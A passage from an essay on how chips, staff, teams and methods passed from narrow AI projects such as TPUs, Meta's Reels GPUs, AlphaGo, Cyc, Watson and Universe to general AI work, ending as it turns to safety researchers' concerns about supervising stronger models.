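Longer reasoning also takes longer to test. If a model needs three weeks to answer, researchers must wait at least three weeks to see whether a change has improved the model. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown describes using many agents at once as a way around this delay. He says this is much faster than using one agent, but less efficient because no single agent has all the information.

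OpenAI used this approach on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that a fluid's speed, under a smooth outside force, can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and exchanged 2.7 million messages. One agent working at their average speed would have needed about 100 years to write as much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

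OpenAI coordinated the 10,000 attempts. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

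OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the work, so the result does not show how much the number of agents contributed. Brown told Patel that there was not yet "very good science" on using agents at this scale.

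## Chips, computing clusters, staff and teams

Large training runs, like the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, need many chips and people to keep them working. General AI projects got many of both from organisations that had assembled them for narrower purposes. Google designed a chip with voice search in mind, Meta bought GPUs to recommend videos, and the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer built a cluster on which DeepSeek later trained language models.

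### Google's chip for voice search

Google considered putting special chips in its data centres as early as 2006, but the few programs that could use them already ran at almost no cost on its spare capacity. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google changed its mind in 2013, when it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech recognition networks. Its engineers designed, built and installed the tensor processing unit (TPU) in 15 months, and it entered service in 2015.

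Running a trained neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding. The TPU had 65,536 units that did this at the same time, using small whole numbers instead of the more precise numbers that training then required. On Google's programs, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time. It could not train networks, so Google bought GPUs for that.

Google's engineers wanted the first TPU to suit later networks as well as those of 2013. By 2016 TPUs were also helping to run search, translation and AlphaGo. When DeepMind trained AlphaZero in 2017, it used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. The first-generation chips couldn't train networks, but they were useful for self-play, which consists largely of running a network to choose moves. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model with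 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs.

The know-how behind the first TPU was mainly in chip design and software. Programs written in TensorFlow, Google's toolkit for neural networks, could run on GPUs or TPUs, so researchers did not have to learn a new machine. But Google probably learned little about long training runs from answering voice queries. If one TPU fails, another can take the next query, but one faulty chip can stop a training job running on thousands of chips.

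### Meta's GPUs for Reels

Recommendation models used the most computing in Facebook's large data centres, according to *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (2021). Reels, the company's short-video service, increased the demand for computing. Facebook had mostly ranked thousands of posts from people and pages a user followed, but for Reels it had to choose from hundreds of millions. It had too few GPUs to catch up with TikTok as quickly as it wanted.

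Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, told Patel in an April 2024 interview (*Mark Zuckerberg*) that he had decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the news feed, then doubled the order to cover a need he could not yet foresee. He said the decision "came from being behind". At the time, he expected to train large models of some kind, but probably for recommending content.

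This is one man's recollection of a decision that turned out well, and he did not give the size of the order. The 350,000 GPUs mentioned in the interview were the whole fleet Meta expected to have by the end of 2024, and many of those were still for recommendations.

Having the GPUs solved only part of the problem. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) explains that the company was used to training many models on relatively few GPUs each. To train a large language model, it had to run one job on thousands of GPUs. If each GPU causes an interruption once every five years, a job on 64 GPUs would stop about once a month, while a job on 16,000 would stop about nine times a day.

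Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used its general-purpose file system and its own training scheduler. The network needed more work. Over four years, Meta had built clusters linked by a form of Ethernet, but the largest had only 4,000 GPUs. It had also linked up to 16,000 GPUs with InfiniBand, a more specialised network, but only in research clusters not fully integrated with its production systems. Meta was unsure which to choose, so it built a cluster of 24,000 GPUs with each and trained the largest model on the Ethernet one.

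Meta's engineers already knew from ranking posts that heavy streams of data are hard to spread over all the available routes. Training more general models caused the same problem, so Meta improved its methods for balancing the streams. It also replaced the ring method for combining gradients, which Baidu had used for speech recognition, with methods such as recursive doubling. With 1,024 processors, a ring needs 2,046 steps and recursive doubling needs 10. In recursive doubling, each processor swaps its total with one partner, then with a member of another pair, then with a member of another group of four, and so on until every processor has the full sum.

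By 2026 Meta was also trying to bring know-how from language models back to advertising. It trains GEM, the model behind its choice of advertisements, on several thousand GPUs. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that infrastructure tuned for language models "does not directly transfer". Users' activity histories range from hundreds of items to tens of thousands, and padding them to the same length can waste up to half the computing. Meta's engineers therefore rewrote much of the low-level code. Fast low-level code depends on the shape of the data, so it is harder to reuse than a scheduler or file system, which can serve almost any training job.

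### High-Flyer's cluster

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, which trades with mathematical models, and in 2023 he founded DeepSeek to work on AGI. He also co-wrote *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the cluster of 10,000 GPUs that DeepSeek used for its early language models. The paper explains that the team designed the cluster with smaller models in mind. When they built it in 2021, many popular neural networks had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory.

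The team therefore chose a cheaper version of NVIDIA's A100 GPU, without fast direct links between the chips. Each server did about 83 per cent as much work as NVIDIA's own server for 60 per cent of the price. With a simpler network as well, the whole cluster cost about half as much.

This saving became a problem with language models, which are often too large for one GPU and have to pass a lot of data between several. The team had left room for connectors between pairs of GPUs and now installed them, but they were unreliable and caused about 43 per cent of the recorded GPU errors over a year.

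The know-how for running the cluster needed less change:

- Scheduling. The system could interrupt a job to make room for another. Researchers had to write programs that saved their progress when this happened and resumed later.
- Recovery from faults. Jobs saved their progress about every five minutes, so a breakdown cost at most a few minutes' work. A program also tested the servers every week and took faulty ones out of use.
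- Network design. The team divided the cluster into two zones with few links between them, which saved money on switches. The scheduler let only one job at a time span both zones.
- Low-level code. NVIDIA's standard software for combining gradients was slow on these servers, so the team wrote its own, which did the adding on the ordinary processors. It moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NVIDIA's, and halved the training time of one image recognition network.

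The cluster worked reasonably well for language models. One DeepSeek model trained 7.4 times as fast with eight times as many GPUs, but only about 12 times as fast with 16 times as many.

DeepSeek applied the same skills to newer hardware when it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 GPUs. It again used training software that its own engineers had written.

An and colleagues thank staff at both DeepSeek and High-Flyer for four years of work on the cluster, which is strong evidence that people as well as machines carried over. There is less evidence that DeepSeek learned from trading itself. The paper's examples of small models recognise images or process text, and none predicts prices. High-Flyer may have contributed mainly by paying for several years of practice in running a large cluster.

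### Collins and the laser builders

An and colleagues published their design, so another laboratory could in principle copy it without hiring anyone from DeepSeek. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar case in physics. In 1970, while looking for a thesis subject, he came across a group at the University of Essex who were trying to copy a new type of laser (Physics Today, *Q&A*, 2021).

A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this laser, the TEA laser, earlier that year. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) saw a great advantage in studying it, because a laboratory that had learned to build one could show that it worked. He found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the knowledge.

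Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser using written sources alone. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or one of the two laboratories had sent someone to work at the other. Of the 12 links that Collins traced, four involved a long stay or a move. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

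The work was difficult partly because even successful builders did not know which details mattered. One British laboratory believed it had to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve, and found this impossible. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with aluminium banister rail. In another laser, success depended on a property of the transformer that people had thought insignificant, and a member of the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his experience.

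Collins accepted that his laser example suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and few people had learned its skills as students. Training large models was also new, and its faults can be just as hard to trace. When a model suddenly gets worse during training, the cause may be the data, the code or a broken chip. An and colleagues found that the GPUs' own checks missed some memory errors, which ruined training runs. An engineer who has seen this before is likely to test the hardware sooner. But software is easier to pass on than a laser, since another team can copy a program exactly and run it, even if nobody there could have written it.

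### Szulanski's survey of companies

Practices can be slow to spread even when nobody has a reason to keep them secret. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied 122 attempts to copy a practice, such as a software development procedure, from one part of a company to another. It used 271 questionnaires from eight companies, answered by the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party who knew about the transfer.

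Managers usually blamed poor motivation for failures, including jealousy between divisions and a dislike of ideas from elsewhere. Szulanski estimated how strongly each possible barrier was linked to difficulty when he considered them all together. A higher weight means a stronger link:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipients lack the knowledge to use the practice | 0.53 |
| People don't fully understand why the practice works | 0.34 |
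| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipients lack motivation | 0.18 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |

Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for this analysis, but the same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis of 142. The survey shows only correlations, and it mostly missed transfers that companies had abandoned. It also covers units with a common owner, and unwillingness to share is surely a bigger obstacle between rival AI companies.

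Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, found that adapting a practice to local conditions made it harder to transfer between countries, though companies may also adapt a practice because they are already having trouble with it.

These results help explain why AI laboratories hire experienced people even when existing staff can read the relevant papers. Experienced hires bring the background knowledge and can often tell colleagues which parts of a practice are essential.

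### Following people between AI projects

Author lists show that many people moved from narrow projects to general ones. Jared Casper, Bryan Catanzaro and Patrick LeGresley worked on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recognition system. In 2019 they were three of the six people at NVIDIA who published Megatron-LM, software for splitting one language model among many GPUs. An and colleagues at DeepSeek describe their own training software as similar to Megatron-LM. Experience from speech recognition may therefore have reached NVIDIA through these three researchers, and then DeepSeek through NVIDIA's published work.

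Researchers made similar moves within DeepMind. The Chinchilla paper, on how to divide computing power between model size and data, has 22 authors. Three had worked on AlphaGo Zero, and a fourth, Erich Elsen, had worked on Deep Speech at Baidu. At OpenAI, Pachocki went from the Dota 2 team to leading work on GPT-4, and Noam Brown joined after working on AI for poker and Diplomacy.

Mark Chen developed trading algorithms at several firms, including Jane Street, before he joined OpenAI in 2018. He then led work on the original Codex model and became chief research officer in 2025. Trading firms and AI laboratories both value people who can program well and find patterns in noisy data, so the move makes sense. But his career is not evidence that he brought a particular practice from trading, and he may have learned most of what he needed at OpenAI.

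Larger counts of staff moves mostly cover moves between general AI laboratories. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. A better test of Collins's idea would check whether laboratories that hired people from large narrow projects had fewer failed training runs than similar laboratories that did not. Laboratories rarely publish their failures, so outsiders would struggle to run this test.

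### DeepMind's project teams

DeepMind also carried over a way of organising people. Academic researchers often work in small groups on their own questions. DeepMind let people work this way too, but when a project looked promising, it assembled a larger team of researchers and engineers with a single goal. The AlphaGo team's goal was to beat a champion, and the 2016 paper that introduced the program had 20 authors. DeepMind kept much of the team together. The first AlphaZero paper had 13 authors, nine of whom had also co-written the 2016 AlphaGo paper.

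DeepMind used the same form for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The team could measure its progress at CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict structures that the organisers have not yet published.

Google used a much larger team for Gemini, its general-purpose model, after it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. Oriol Vinyals, who had led DeepMind's project on the video game StarCraft II, became one of Gemini's technical leaders. The first Gemini report credits more than 900 people. A team of 20 working on a game-playing program can discuss every change and judge it by whether the program wins more games. Google had to divide the work on Gemini among groups because it involved hundreds of people and many abilities to improve, and a change that helps one group's results may harm another's.

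DeepMind may not have learned to use dedicated project teams from its work on games, since engineers in many industries work in such teams. Some of the same people led both its narrow and its more general AI projects, which is stronger evidence of transfer.

### Secrecy, non-compete terms and lawsuits

Competition limited how much know-how even Collins's laser builders shared. None of them reported being flatly refused a visit to another laboratory, but hosts sometimes answered only what they were asked. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most advanced British laboratory was the most open, and Collins thought this was because it had the least to fear from the others.

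Competition gives leading AI companies a reason to keep their methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Hiring a rival's staff is then one of the few ways to learn its methods.

California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete terms, so an engineer can leave one laboratory and join its rival the next day, but employers in Britain can enforce non-compete terms that are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. AI changes so fast that a year's delay may make particular secrets worthless, though a general skill such as finding faults in a training run should stay useful for longer.

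Even in California, departing employees may not take trade secrets with them. Waymo, a self-driving car company, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

Elon Musk's company xAI brought a similar case against OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

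xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the revised case on 15 June. This time she did not allow another attempt. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer to reveal secrets about the chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's staff knew he might have revealed any. She also held that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

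The ruling gives laboratories some room to ask recruits about their experience, but engineers still run a risk. xAI sued the engineer separately, and he also faced a criminal case. The lawyer Sarah Tishler described his dilemma in comments quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026). If he refused to answer questions in the civil case, xAI could argue that his silence counted against him, but if he answered, prosecutors could use what he said.

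## Cyc, Watson and Universe, where methods failed as the task widened

Good chips and experienced staff are little help if a borrowed method stops working on a wider task. This happened to Cyc, which applied expert-system methods to common sense, and to Watson, a quiz-playing program that IBM adapted to advise doctors. It also happened to OpenAI's Universe, which extended research on Atari games to almost anything a person can do on a computer.

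### From expert systems to common sense

An expert system is a program that reasons with rules supplied by specialists. To build one for medicine, an engineer interviews doctors, writes down their rules of thumb ("if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease") and tests the program on cases the doctors have already judged. Many companies used expert systems in the 1980s. The computer maker DEC saved about $40 million a year with one that worked out which parts a customer's order needed.

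These programs could fail absurdly outside their own field. Doug Lenat liked to tell how a medical program had diagnosed his rusty car with measles after he told it about the reddish spots. The program had no rule that cars don't catch diseases. In 1984 Lenat set out to write down what specialists and everyone else take for granted, in rules such as "You have to be awake to eat." In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compared the result to an expert system for all everyday objects and actions.

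Lenat's team started with encyclopedia articles but soon became more interested in what the writers had left out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how staff looked for places where a text relied on the reader's common sense. If a sentence says that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know the head is the horse's. If "head" is changed to "roof", they know the roof is the barn's. Staff then recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and tried to generalise, for instance to the rule that animals have heads.

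They wrote the rules in formal logic. The rule that people love their children looks like this:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

One of Cyc's rules is that people love their children. Suppose a user asks whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can combine this rule with others, such as that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. It assumes the parent is not smiling, finds that this contradicts the rules, and concludes that the parent is smiling. Since some parents don't love their children, Cyc treats each rule as true by default and the conclusion as a strong argument rather than a proof. The user can inspect every step of the reasoning.

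### Why Cyc never learned to read

Lenat expected engineers to write only part of Cyc's knowledge. He thought a program could learn only things close to the knowledge it already had, so people had to give it many rules first. He hoped Cyc would start learning by reading in the mid-1990s, once it had about a million rules.

By 1995 Lenat's team had spent about 100 person-years writing about a million rules and facts, called assertions, for Cyc. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus put the totals at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. Staff had tools to speed up the work, but people still checked every assertion by hand. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc did not understand ordinary language as well as ChatGPT. They tried having GPT-3 translate an English question into Cyc's logic. The translation had a date, rather than a person, touching a blue object, though they thought Cyc might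 be able to correct such mistakes.

Liu's 2025 critical retrospective, *Cyc*, gives a total of 30 million rules at a cost of $200 million, or about $7 a rule. That total works out to about 15,000 assertions per person-year over Cyc's whole history, compared with 10,000 up to 1995. The rate should have risen far more if Cyc had learned to read. New assertions did become much cheaper after about 2015, but that may be because customers had already written down many of the business rules that staff then added.

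Cyc's general reasoning method could in principle use any rule in the system, but with so many rules it was too slow to be useful. Lenat and his colleagues found that the method had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and they quietly turned it off around 2013. By then Cyc relied on specialised reasoning programs, including one that only balanced chemical equations. The number of these programs grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100.

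When Cyc was too slow at a new job, staff showed its reasoning to experts and asked how they solved the problem in fewer steps. Staff often turned the answer into another specialised program, so they were collecting experts' shortcuts one field at a time, as the builders of expert systems had done.

### Judgements of Cyc

Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that let doctors at the Cleveland Clinic type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is a heart operation). The system was meant to find candidates for clinical studies and explain why it had chosen them. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for chains of cause and effect that might explain a statistical link between a mutation and a disease. Researchers could then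 check the predictions against patients' records.

Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, said in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that the project had produced many new ideas. He believes techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, but regarded Cyc as a magnificent experiment that showed logic alone was not enough.

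Liu is harsher, and finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai (2025) quotes a passage from the retrospective saying that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. Lenat's company, Cycorp, published so little that outsiders could easily have missed some successes. In 2015 Marcus himself, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. But if Cycorp had built a general intelligence, it would have had a strong commercial reason to demonstrate it.

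One of Lenat's predictions has since failed a fairly clear test. In 1995 he wrote that statistics could not determine who "they" were when police arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Language models trained to predict text now handle such sentences easily. Lenat and Marcus also pointed to errors by language models. In 2023 ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. The criticism was fair at the time, but developers have since made such errors much rarer without writing rules about death.

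### How Watson played Jeopardy!

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. AI experts called the win even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov. *Jeopardy!* clues cover almost any subject and often involve wordplay, so Watson seemed much less narrow than a chess program.

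Suppose a clue says that in May 1898 Portugal marked the 400th anniversary of this explorer's arrival in India. Watson worked in four steps:

1. It analysed the clue to find what kind of answer it needed, in this case an explorer.
2. It searched a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and listed possible answers, often hundreds of them.
3. It looked for evidence for each candidate and ran more than 100 scoring programs. One might check that Vasco da Gama was an explorer, while another subtracted 400 from 1898 and looked for a landing in 1498.
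4. It combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right, and pressed the buzzer only if the best estimate was high enough.

The basic formula for the last step has the same shape as the one for reward models:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Each s is a score, and each w is a weight for how much that score matters. With made-up weights, suppose w₀ is −2, being an explorer adds 2 and matching the date adds 1.5. For da Gama, who meets both conditions, z is 1.5 and the confidence is about 82 per cent. For an explorer with the wrong date, z is 0 and the confidence is 50 per cent.

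The weights came from training on thousands of old clues with known answers. *Jeopardy!* suited this method because the show had a large archive, new clues resembled old ones, and nearly all the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

### Watson in cancer hospitals

The day after the win, IBM announced in an advertisement that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the project, warned colleagues against promising too much because they had built Watson for a trivia game. By 2017 IBM was also offering Watson for pharmaceuticals and sports coverage, but *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) found it unclear whether these uses had brought much profit or new business.

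IBM marketed Watson as "cognitive computing" rather than AGI, and sold separate products for particular fields. Watson is still a useful comparison because IBM tried to extend a method that worked on one task to many others, as developers of general systems must.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston planned to use Watson to read patients' records and medical literature and suggest treatments, starting with leukaemia. The hospital spent $62 million, according to BigDATAwire (2021), and shelved the project without using it to treat patients. Some of the trouble had little to do with AI. MD Anderson changed its electronic records system during the project, and nobody had connected Watson to the new one. University auditors criticised the spending and contracts but did not assess the science.

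Watson also had difficulty reading patient records. When researchers tested it on MD Anderson's files, it correctly identified clear facts such as the diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time, but the timing of treatments less than two-thirds of the time. In *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems could not understand ambiguity in medical documents and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice.

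At Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, doctors helped IBM train a separate product, Watson for Oncology. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that the recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics, although IBM had promoted Watson's ability to draw on a huge medical literature. Like an expert system's, its advice could be no better than that of the people who trained it.

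In 2018 the health news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that many of the training cases were invented. There were about 100 to 600 cases for each cancer. An invented patient has no medical outcome, so Watson could learn which treatment Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred but not whether it worked. A few doctors at one wealthy American hospital also could not represent the range of patients and practices elsewhere.

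The documents described some of Watson's advice as unsafe and incorrect. In one case, Watson suggested giving a patient who was bleeding badly a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering replied that this was a test, not advice about a real patient.

IBM had acknowledged in 2017 that the product was in its infancy but said it was improving rapidly and saved doctors time. The company said that by the end of that year the product would cover 12 cancers that made up 80 per cent of the world's cases. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health business, cited patients who said it had given them peace of mind. After STAT's report, IBM said it had kept improving the product using client feedback and new evidence. Saving doctors time and reassuring patients are real benefits, but they don't show that patients received better treatment.

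### No answer key for medicine

Mark Kris, who led Sloan Kettering's work with Watson, gave another reason why Watson did not learn from medical articles as doctors do. The information that changes a doctor's practice may not be the main point of a study. His example was a drug that worked dramatically in a study of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors began testing people with lung cancer for the relevant mutation, but four patients would hardly change the advice of a system that looks for statistical patterns.

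MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017) describes how Paul Tang, a doctor who worked for IBM's health business, asked when his wife would return to her normal routine after a knee replacement. Her surgeon didn't know. Tang learned that most doctors don't know how their patients manage at home after treatment.

This undermined the last step of Watson's method. Watson could still list possible treatments and collect evidence for them, but it needed many past cases with reliable answers to weigh that evidence. In cancer care, two good doctors may disagree, and years may pass before anyone knows which was right. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

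### One program for many Atari games

A video game avoids this problem by giving a player a score. In 2013 researchers at the University of Alberta published the Arcade Learning Environment, a test suite of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It let researchers run one learning program on dozens of different games. DeepMind tried its program on seven games that year and on 49 in 2015. The program received only the picture on the screen and the score. To compare results between games, DeepMind used a percentage:

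100 × (program's score − random score) / (person's score − random score)

The program's results are percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and DeepMind's human tester is 100. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, random play scored about 2 points, the tester about 32 and the program about 401, or roughly 1,300 per cent on this scale. The program reached at least 75 per cent in 29 of the 49 games.

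DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new copy from scratch each time. The results therefore showed a general way to learn, but no single copy had learned all the games. The program scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. Random play almost never earned those points, so the program had no success to learn from.

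### Universe

OpenAI tried to extend this approach in December 2016. In *Universe*, the company noted that AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go but could not learn another board game from an explanation. OpenAI wanted one agent to use its experience of some tasks to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

Universe let an agent see a computer's screen and control its keyboard and mouse through remote-desktop software. Researchers could therefore turn almost any program into a training task without seeing its code. The first release had the Atari games and 1,000 games made with Flash, a tool for putting animations on web pages. It also had 80 small web tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a button to answering an email in a simulated inbox. OpenAI was working on more realistic tasks, such as filling in a form to search for a flight.

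Jack Clark, who helped to build Universe, expected such environments and computing power to become more important than fixed datasets, and called them the new "strategic battleground" (Clark, 2016, *Import AI*). OpenAI took inspiration from ImageNet and hoped that agents would improve as quickly on Universe as image-recognition programs had on that dataset. It promised a test of transfer between tasks within weeks.

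But scores were harder to read than on the Atari. The Arcade Learning Environment could read each score from the game's memory, but Flash games stored theirs in too many different ways. OpenAI trained a neural network to read the numbers on the screen instead. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward that an agent could learn from. Agents also had to cope with network delays and act in real time, so researchers could not speed up the games as they could many simulations.

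Even so, the system worked on simple games. An agent learned Pong in an hour and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored −11 because the game ran at four times its normal speed. Agents also learned several racing games. Reinforcement learning failed on some of the web tasks, but agents could solve them by imitating recordings of people.

By 2018 OpenAI had dropped Universe in favour of Gym Retro, which ran old console games and could read their scores from memory.

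### Why computer use worked later

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked on the web tasks in Universe. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project had been "way too early". An agent that hit keys and clicked at random would almost never earn a reward, so it would use a vast amount of computation and learn nothing. He thought OpenAI needed to train a language model first.

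If a flight search takes ten correct actions in a row, and a random agent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right, the agent will succeed about once in 20¹⁰ attempts, or 10 trillion. At one attempt a second, its first success would take more than 300,000 years on average. An agent that already gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce.

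A language model can provide that head start. It has been trained on many pages about flights, so it can connect an instruction to travel on Friday with a box marked "departure date". An agent in Universe had to discover by trial and error that the letters on a button meant anything. Recordings of people also gave the agent a head start by showing it some successful attempts, but only for the tasks that someone had recorded.

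Developers later returned to much the same interface, in which an agent looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop software and, according to the company, can fill in forms and organise calendars. OpenAI's idea of training agents to use ordinary software was therefore sound, but when it tried this in 2016, it had no suitable model to start from.

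Karpathy is describing his own project nine years later, knowing what worked. But OpenAI's 2016 results support him, because agents failed at some web tasks when they learned by trial and error and succeeded when they learned from human examples. The shortage of usable rewards and the slow, real-time training probably contributed to the failure too.

### Were the games a mistake?

Karpathy extends his criticism to AI researchers' whole focus on games after 2013, which he calls a "misstep". He wanted an agent that could do work such as an accountant's, and could not see how playing more games would lead to one.

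Patel put the opposing case, based on Rich Sutton's views. An animal is born without language or labelled data and has to make sense of everything from experience. An AI system might likewise watch a computer screen and work out what is going on, without first reading much of the internet. Karpathy replied that evolution builds abilities into animals' brains, which is why a zebra can run within minutes of birth. Like Amodei, he compares pretraining to evolution, and he considers pretraining a crude but practical substitute.

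Patel objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to store every connection in a brain, so evolution might provide a way to learn, whereas pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining provides both and that models may rely too heavily on the knowledge. He would like to remove some of that knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core" of problem-solving skills. Sutton's approach may still work one day, but Universe is evidence that it was not practical with the methods and computers of 2016.

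It is fair to call games a "misstep" as a direct route to a general assistant, but the word is too harsh for what researchers learned from them. The Dota 2 project, for example, helped convince OpenAI that running existing methods at a much larger scale was worth the money.

### Feedback, data and prior knowledge

Poor feedback affected all three projects, but it would have been easier to fix in some than in others. In Universe, a task could give a clear signal of success, and a better starting model made success common enough to learn from. In cancer care, some results would take years to arrive even with a much better program, and hospitals might never record others. Lenat's staff could tell whether an individual answer from Cyc made sense, but Cyc had no regular public test of common sense, so outsiders could not tell whether another million rules had made it more capable.

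Unrepresentative data did the most damage to Watson for Oncology, because invented patients lack many of the complications that real patients have. It mattered less for Universe. Flash games are a poor sample of office work, but agents also struggled with web tasks that OpenAI had designed to resemble office work.

Universe failed mostly because its agents lacked prior knowledge. This supports Lenat's argument, which he had made since the 1980s, that a program must know a great deal before it can learn much more. Agents built on language models also fit that view. But Lenat was wrong that people would have to write common sense down as rules. He believed this because writers so rarely state it, yet language models learned much of it from ordinary text.

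A modern language model would probably read MD Anderson's records much better than Watson did. But it could not learn from Sloan Kettering's invented patients which treatments work, so the hospitals would still need to follow real patients and record their outcomes.

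## Does practice on narrow systems prepare developers for general ones?

The developers of Watson and Universe learned which methods would fail by trying them on the wider task. Learning this way would be dangerous with a general AI powerful enough to do serious harm, so some safety researchers want developers to practise on weaker systems first. They worry most about supervision, because people can correct a model only if they can tell good work from bad, and this gets harder as the model comes to know more than they do.

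### Cotra's proposal

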